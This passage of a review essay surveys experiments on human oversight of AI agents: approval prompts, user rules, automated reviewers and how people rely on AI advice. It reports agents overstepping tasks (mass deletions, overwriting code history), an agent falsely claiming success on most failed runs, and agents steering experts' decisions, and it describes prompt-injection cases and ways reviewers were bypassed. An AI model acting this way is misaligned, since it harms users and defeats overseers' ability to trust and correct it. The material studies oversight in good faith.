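People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided whether to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Rules did not reliably save time either, although they might over a longer period because people write them only once.

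The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead had the user's explicit approval. Even for private information, where "never" would not have blocked anything the task required, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

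That explains why the rules did little good, but not why people with rules did worse than people without any. The group with no rules answered a prompt for every overreach action and approved 40 per cent of them, while the rules group approved 67 per cent of those it was asked about. Some of this gap may be selection, because the people most opposed to an action could have chosen "never" and so would not have seen the prompt. But selection cannot explain all of it, because 60 per cent of the overreach in the rules group went ahead when rules and prompts are counted together, still more than the 40 per cent in the group without rules. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already been careful enough, or took each prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving. The experiment cannot test either guess. It does show that intentions were weak, since 17 of the 35 approved at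 least one action of a kind they had said minutes earlier the assistant should never take.

In the automated-review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and three required ones for participants to decide on. Blocking everything it flagged would have given a catch rate of 100 per cent and a false-stop rate of 27 per cent. The participants approved nearly all of the legitimate actions, which cut the false-stop rate to about 3 per cent, but they also approved almost half of the overreach actions, which cut the catch rate to about 54 per cent.

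It is less clear whether those approvals were mistakes. Yan classed an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, regardless of what the participant wanted. In every group, more than 80 per cent of the people who saw the prompt for the call to the airport approved it, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. With that call excluded, people approved 32 per cent of the overreach prompts when they reviewed every action, 40 per cent with automated review and 61 per cent with their own rules, so the designs still rank in the same order. But someone who approves a lounge pass may simply want one. The study measures how well each design keeps an agent to its task, which is only part of what a user wants from a control.

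Participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and they reported feeling in control under all three designs. Because the designs differ in several ways, the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of using four rather coarse categories. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved every action was similar, at 25 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

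### The invoice report

In both of these studies, the prompt described the action that mattered. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examined actions that look harmless until the user knows what came before them.

In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One of the vendors' notes contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. A few steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who reads every word of the request has no reason to refuse. Sending the file is forbidden only because its contents came from the raw invoices, which the agent copied in an earlier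 step.

The researchers built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to show users that history. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. This statement links to the steps behind it, as recorded by software that monitors the agent rather than by the agent itself. The screen does not label the action a violation, leaving that judgement to the user.

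Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, 20 people on each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's restrictions. Converted into catch rates and false-stop rates, the results are:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
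| The same, plus exact details | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, whether or not they were assembled for the reader. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, but only the ledger assembles them, so the last two rows test whether that helps. It may help, since people approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, but the 95 per cent credible interval (the range of values the data leave most plausible) ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues had too few participants to settle the question, with 20 per version, and had not registered their analysis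 in advance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where a summary ought to help most, people approved 7 of 30 with each version.

Reading the ledger's extra information at the median pace would take an hour and 50 minutes on a day with 200 prompts. If the user refused legitimate actions at the same rate as the volunteers, she would block about 28 of them a day. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, she would catch one roughly every six or seven working days. A real user would see harmful requests far less often than the volunteers did and would probably refuse fewer actions, both harmful and legitimate.

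Every statement that the volunteers saw was also correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. In the seven missed cases, a user who has learned to rely on the statement above the buttons could be worse off than one who never had it. The researchers acknowledge this risk and propose testing people with deliberately wrong statements.

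### Why the catch rates differ so much

No experiment has varied all the conditions that differ among these three, so any explanation of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent is partly guesswork, though some explanations are more plausible than others.

Session length can explain little of the gap between the studies. Anthropic's testers saw many prompts, and fatigue can explain why their refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent during the session, while the other participants made only a dozen or so decisions. But even the testers' early rate was well below the 45 per cent that Hossain's volunteers caught with the most basic prompt.

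The prompt's content is also a poor explanation for the low figure. Content made a 31-point difference in the invoice study, where the bare prompt left out the decisive fact. Anthropic's testers were shown the decisive fact, in a command the company considered plainly dangerous, and as professionals they should have been able to understand it.

How often bad actions appeared probably matters more. Half of the requests in the invoice study were violations, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a whole session, which is much closer to real use. In the baggage-screening experiments, too, people missed more targets when targets were rare.

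The participants also had different tasks. Hossain's volunteers only had to review. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had come to do coding work, and the prompts interrupted it. Parasuraman and Manzey linked this kind of divided attention to complacency.

Stakes cannot explain the differences between the studies, since no participant in any of them was protecting their own inbox or spending their own money, but low stakes may have lowered all the figures. The 14 per cent is therefore best treated as the result for a distracted person with little to lose who meets a single rare danger, not as a general rate at which people catch dangerous actions. The 76 per cent came from volunteers who were looking for trouble and had a good prompt, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from a busy user.

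### Choosing when to ask

If users' attention is limited, a designer has to decide when during a task to ask for it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use commercial agents that asked for confirmation only at the end, and seven disliked being asked only then. When the result was wrong, users typically checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

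Their model puts a time on each part of this routine. If the agent completes each step correctly with probability p, the chance that the first mistake since the last check comes at step m is

p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

The model finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time, working backwards from the last step, which always has a check. For each possible position of the next check, it multiplies the time needed to find and repair a mistake at each step by the chance of that mistake, then adds the time the check takes.

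If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right (p = 0.9), it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time. With a single check at the end, it has to redo 4.1 steps on average in the first round of repairs. An extra check after step five reduces this to about 2.6. At 20 seconds a step, the researchers' assumption for online shopping, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of redoing, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

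In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, photo editing and a cooking game, with checks either at points set by the model or only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The time saved depended almost entirely on when the mistake occurred. Scheduled checks saved about 29 per cent when it came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Participants had unusually good reason to pay attention, because six of their seven trials contained a mistake.

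The model assumes that a user who checks will notice what is wrong. If she notices only 14 per cent of the time, the extra check in the ten-step example is worth about 4 seconds instead of 30, and she might as well skip it. The model also assumes that right and wrong are easy to tell apart. In the early observations, some users could not decide whether a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links was an error, which is the same difficulty the traveller has.

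The model counts only time, and this limitation matters more as agents improve. With an agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right, the extra check saves about half a second. A scheduler that considers only time would drop it, even if step six is a non-refundable booking. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting factors such as money and risk, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The most sensible reading of all four studies seems to be that a few prompts should be fixed according to the consequences of the action, and the rest scheduled or left out.

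### Whether an automated reviewer still counts as human oversight

Anthropic has gone further and replaced most of the prompts with an automated reviewer that, according to its *Choose a permission mode*, "reviews actions instead of you". In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the automated reviewer is not entirely safe but noted that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking, which isn't safe either. A user who can block every dangerous command but stops only 14 per cent of them has little effective control. A reviewer that stops 89 per cent prevents more of the actions she would have objected to.

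Defenders can also argue that the reviewer acts on the user's authority. In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer reads her messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. It treats anything she did not ask for as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. She can add her own rules about what to trust and what to block, and control returns to her after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. On this view, she still oversees the agent, much as a manager oversees staff through a deputy.

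The automated reviewer is less like a deputy than it seems. The March evaluation included 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could have said better than any model whether she had consented. Mitchell and colleagues recommend supplementing human review with automated checks for properties that require no judgement, but deciding whether a user consented does require judgement.

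Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objects on different grounds. In March, he argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that protection based on a model is inherently unreliable because the same input may not always get the same answer. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed limits on file and network access. In August, he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to work, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

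Those claims rest on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with the automated reviewer on. But with every permission check switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent. The agents resisted almost all attacks by themselves, so the test provides very little evidence about how well the reviewer works.

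Willison's counterexample is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a command called "fetch-model-files", which sounds routine but steals the user's data. He doubted that any version of the reviewer could catch it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this kind of weakness with pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical and only the code behind the command differed. In one task of each pair, that code destroyed a file. Reviewers that read only the text mostly treated the two tasks alike. The researchers' own system first ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and showed a model what had changed. It blocked the command in 84 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers ran Anthropic's reviewer with other companies' models, so the result is stronger evidence against judging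 commands by their text than against Anthropic's product. Trying commands out first also has a limit in the traveller's case, because an email to a hotel cannot be undone after a trial.

None of this supports bringing back the prompts, since a person reading "fetch-model-files" would be fooled too. Later in August, after a security researcher had got past the automated reviewer, Willison (2026) again concluded that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox, which enforces limits without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic says that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep and that any task needing the network breaks the isolation. This is a fair objection for an agent that books hotels, because it has to be able to contact them. A spending cap or a list of permitted recipients would suit that agent better than a sealed environment.

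Whether the result is still human oversight depends on the action. When the automated reviewer passes a doubtful action to the user, as the model in Yan's experiment did, she makes the decision, and the reviewer has helped her notice that one was needed. When the reviewer allows an action on its own, she never learns that there was a decision to make. She may be safer, and she can no longer be blamed for approving a command she never saw, but she is not overseeing that action. Calling this oversight by delegation would be more convincing if she had chosen the reviewer, but many users have it only because it is the default, and the company that makes the agent also makes the reviewer and writes its standard rules.

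In March, Anthropic wrote that the reviewer was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. Yet people in one study missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people review a few important changes far better than they review the fiftieth prompt of a session, and Anthropic did not test that.

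## Experiments on checking AI advice and finished AI work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers reviewed finished work and still handed in most of its hidden mistakes, although they could take their time, look at the whole result and try it out. Those advantages should make reviewing a few finished pieces of work easier than answering prompts all day.

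### Code that passes its checks

Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote code straight into the file. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect: it broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

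Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers recorded an outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was barely higher after a fix (4.30) than after a miss (4.12), so asking these programmers whether they were sure would have done little to identify the misses.

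Most of them did review the code. The table shows how far their reviews got.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop comes between the first two rows, where people checked the work but not for anything specific. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. That test is quick to run, but someone has to think of it. The Lisbon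 traveller is in the same position if her agent took the conference dates from an old email. She can reread the booking confirmation without finding the mistake, but would see it at once if she opened the latest email.

Programming skill helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, which casts doubt on the hope that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them. The useful skill seems to be the one the agent replaces, and Bainbridge expected that kind of skill to fade.

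In the study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them. The evidence for this is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The 11 tasks came from six people, and even if each task counts as independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 41 per cent. Defects also varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in the billing task, although the difference between the 50 and 9 per cent rates survived an adjustment for this. Overall, participants did about as well before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).

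People who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed the defect, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A product that treated clicks and keystrokes as signs of attention might therefore rate some of its best reviewers as inattentive. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

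The 39 per cent figure applies only to these defects. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a mistake, which should have kept people alert, but the code had no real use. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked serious work more.

### Answers from a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make finished work easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

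In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent's log listed its steps and included screenshots, but participants found it long and repetitive.

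The second study replaced most of that reading with one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Participants used each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But their reasons for accepting wrong answers support the ranking, because many said the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow such a process, such as opening the official site and finding the price page, and still read the wrong line.

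The researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Each of 12 new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the log and 77.1 per cent with the checklist, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the improvement came entirely from right answers, two of which they rejected with the log and none with the checklist.

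With the checklist, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But people who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. There were so few participants that the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. One likely cause of the higher confidence is that the checklist relied on the agent's own record, so the interface displayed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

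### Overreliance and sensible reliance

Measures of how people use AI advice have to distinguish overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Catch rates and false-stop rates separate two kinds of mistake in the same way. Someone relies on advice sensibly if they accept it mostly when it is right and reject it mostly when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, to three people.

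| Person | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Advice followed (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows four in five at random | 16 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Judges each case well | 6 | 6 | 80 | 88 |

The last two people each override the system 20 times, so a company that recorded only acceptance rates could not tell them apart. The good judge is right in 14 of those overrides and the random one in 4. With yes-or-no decisions, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad does better to follow a good adviser every time, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove laziness.

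Measuring the effect of AI advice also requires knowing what people would have decided without it. If the traveller would have misread the conference dates herself, the agent's wrong dates did not cause her mistake. Experiments therefore need either a group that decides without advice or a record of each person's answer before they saw the advice.

An experiment can also measure how often people accept wrong advice without measuring how often they reject correct advice. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirt, and supplied AI advice that was consistently wrong. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026)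 reports that with the advice, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent and "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent. This shows that people will give up a well-founded "I don't know" for a confident wrong answer. It cannot show that they relied on AI too much in general, because rejecting all the advice was the best policy in this experiment but would be a poor one with a system that is usually right.

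Across many experiments, people have been bad at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the humans or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

Most of those experiments predate current language models, but later work points the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) that used questions from a law school admission test. A language model's answers improved people's accuracy by 10 per cent, but people with the model did 4 per cent worse than the model alone. Researchers at MIT have identified another way collaboration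 can make decisions worse. People can mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion, according to *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026). If the traveller and her agent have both read the same outdated email, their agreement about the date is not further evidence that it is right.

Professional reviewers do not necessarily do better. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This looks like the random follower in the table, but the task was also harder than spotting a wrong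 fact, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and each recommendation may look defensible by itself. Participants also said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is a problem of motive more than attention.

### What explanations change

If people accept bad advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, an explanation should help them reject it. But an explanation could also lead people to accept more bad advice by making it sound well reasoned.

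Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw some facts about the person and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right between 67 and 76 per cent of the time. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The researchers had expected persuasion to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

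Those two results are compatible. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 5 in every 100 recommendations, right or wrong, from a system that is right 70 per cent of the time. They gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, so accuracy rises by 2 points, which is easy to miss in an experiment. The explanation has made reviewers more likely to accept the AI's answer in general, but no better at finding its mistakes.

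A field experiment found a similar effect among people doing real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 submissions to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Screeners worked alone, with only an AI recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw the AI's recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those working alone. Their decisions were also better, but the rationales did not improve them further.

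*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that the effect of rationales depended on the type of criterion. For subjective criteria, people followed recommendations with a rationale 12 points more often than those without one. For objective criteria, there was no significant difference. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but can check much less of a fluent paragraph about whether an idea is promising.

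A later version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to explanations. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. The explanations suppressed "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly rejecting bad advice. Screeners were particularly likely to follow an explained recommendation to reject an idea, so they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

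The consultancy Okoone gives agreement rates from the same version. Screeners agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time whether or not it gave explanations. People who never saw its advice made the same decision as the AI 54 per cent of the time, so nearly three-quarters of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The similar rates in the two AI groups also do not show the increase in wrong rejections.

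The 2025 paper reported that both AI groups beat people working alone, so the evidence does not establish that explanations cancel the benefit of AI advice. In all versions, recommendations with rationales led to no better decisions than recommendations alone. Decisions were scored by how closely they matched four experts' judgement of young projects, and those experts may also have been wrong.

Ruth Cohen and colleagues also made their claim more cautious when they revised *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which compared four kinds of support for visual reasoning problems. People recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2 per cent of the time when given a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent of the time when given the model's estimated probabilities for the possible answers. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first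 version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title. The August revision dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). It concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

The same difficulty may arise in medicine. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions, using either an AI prediction alone or one with additional information such as a written explanation. DHInsights reports that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

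Explanations can also lead people to override AI recommendations more often without making their overrides more accurate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that these people suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. A company could present the extra overrides as evidence of vigilant staff, even though the decisions were no better or fairer.

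### Advice on questions with two good answers

The two counts work only if somebody knows which advice was wrong. But many of the decisions people hand to agents have several defensible answers, such as whether to book a quiet hotel or a central one. Researchers can still measure how much the agent influences these decisions by randomly choosing which answer it favours.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, did this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For four choices of method and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

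Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the decisions about method, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. On their own, the coin flips for those decisions predicted 82 per cent of the final policy recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half considered the recommendation more their own work than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

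None of these choices was a mistake, and an expert with no strong view may reasonably accept a good argument for either option. But if the coin had landed differently, the agent would have made an equally honest case for the other option, and most participants would apparently have chosen it. A reviewer of their reports would find sound methods and a human author who stood by them. The traveller could likewise give three good reasons for choosing the central hotel without realising that all three came from the agent.

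### What has helped, and what it costs

A visible sign of failure is the simplest aid, since it tells people that there is something to find. Agents often do not provide one. *CURA* (2026) examined an agent that fully solved four out of five desktop tasks. The agent ended 90 per cent of its failed runs by claiming it had completed the task, and it did not declare failure in any of them. *CURA* also describes a separate monitor that looks for trouble in the agent's behaviour, with a limit on how many false alarms it may raise. The monitor gave a median of 31 steps' warning. That would let a traveller stop the agent well before the booking page, if she is still there to see the warning and can work out what it refers to.

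Seeing their own results may have helped Dissanayake's programmers more than the visible failures did. After three tasks, they learned which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of them recognised the defects. Their average confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers could give this feedback only because they had planted the defects, whereas ordinary users may learn about a hidden mistake months later or never.

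Another approach makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues had a similar result with language models, where some of their interventions reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

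Deciding first suits a loan officer or a doctor, who has to form a judgement anyway, much better than it suits the user of an agent, who wanted to hand that work over. Someone using an agent to book a trip could instead decide beforehand what to check, such as whether the dates match the latest email and what the refund terms are on the hotel's own page. Most of the failed code reviews lacked a useful target like these. No experiment described here has tested whether choosing targets in advance would give reviewers useful ones, but choosing them would take far less work than planning the whole trip.

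Showing how confident the AI is takes very little of the user's time. Cohen's figures suggest that it helps but don't establish it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance on it, meaning they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written explanations had no significant effect. The method depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong, so it would not help with an agent that reports high confidence in a date it took from the wrong email.

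The remaining option is to make checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary by reading the original text or studying the AI's explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, who studies overreliance, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. This approach has a limit, since Grunde-McLaughlin's checklist cut the time needed to find an error by 15 per cent but did not change the number of errors found. An easy check also has to show people the facts the answer depends on. A link to the sentence in the organisers' latest email would do that for the traveller in a few seconds, while a green tick beside "dates confirmed" would only repeat the agent's conclusion.

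As with approval prompts, even a good check may not be worth the time it takes. The programmers who fixed a defect took roughly five minutes longer than those who missed it. If careful review adds five minutes to every task and 1 task in 20 has a hidden defect, a user spends 100 extra minutes for every defect she has a chance of finding. That is reasonable for payroll software but far too long for a script that renames holiday photos.

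## Usage records: how people use the controls they are given

Participants in most of the experiments had little to lose, while people who use an agent in their own projects have files, customers and deadlines at stake. Product logs record what these users click over hundreds of thousands of sessions but rarely what they noticed or wanted, so a careful user and a bored one can leave the same record.

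The most detailed published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. If both counts cover similar users and prompts, the share refused fell by more than half in about five months. Either greater user fatigue or improvements in the agent could explain the change.

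Programmers reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible. However, rejecting a plan and asking for changes is also an ordinary way of working with Claude, and people who get a plan to review may have harder tasks. The rejections do show that these users don't approve everything they are shown.

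Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests why users treat plans differently. A model reviewed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Approval prompts mostly cover execution, which these users largely left to the agent. Similarly, the Lisbon traveller would care which hotel her agent picks but not which button it presses on the hotel's website. But a button that deletes something or makes a payment can look like any other.

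### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are approving actions reflexively, though Anthropic argues that Claude Code's rate of 97 per cent suggests many are. If 1 action in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of actions. Claude Code's users, who refuse 30 in every 1,000, would then be refusing too many.

If p is the share of actions that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false-stop rate, the approval rate is

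1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

When 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a bad action, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 per cent lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining variation in the approval rate comes from the false-stop rate. The four reviewers below each answer 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are for bad actions.

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused (of 100) | Legitimate actions refused (of 99,900) | Approval rate |
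|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3 | 2,997 | 97% |
| Alert but fussy | 95 | 2,905 | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate, although one lets through 97 bad actions and the other 5.

An approval rate of 97 per cent would prove that users were missing bad actions only if more than 3 per cent of the actions were bad. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so a 97 per cent approval rate would have meant that users approved at least nine-tenths of the overreach. Nobody has published the share of real Claude Code prompts that involve overreach, and that share depends on who judges what counts as overreach.

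OpenAI's automated reviewer had both a high approval rate and a high catch rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and the reviewer decides whether to allow those that need to go beyond it. It approved 99.1 per cent of real requests from OpenAI's own staff and refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, but the approval rate did not show whether the reviewer could spot a dangerous action.

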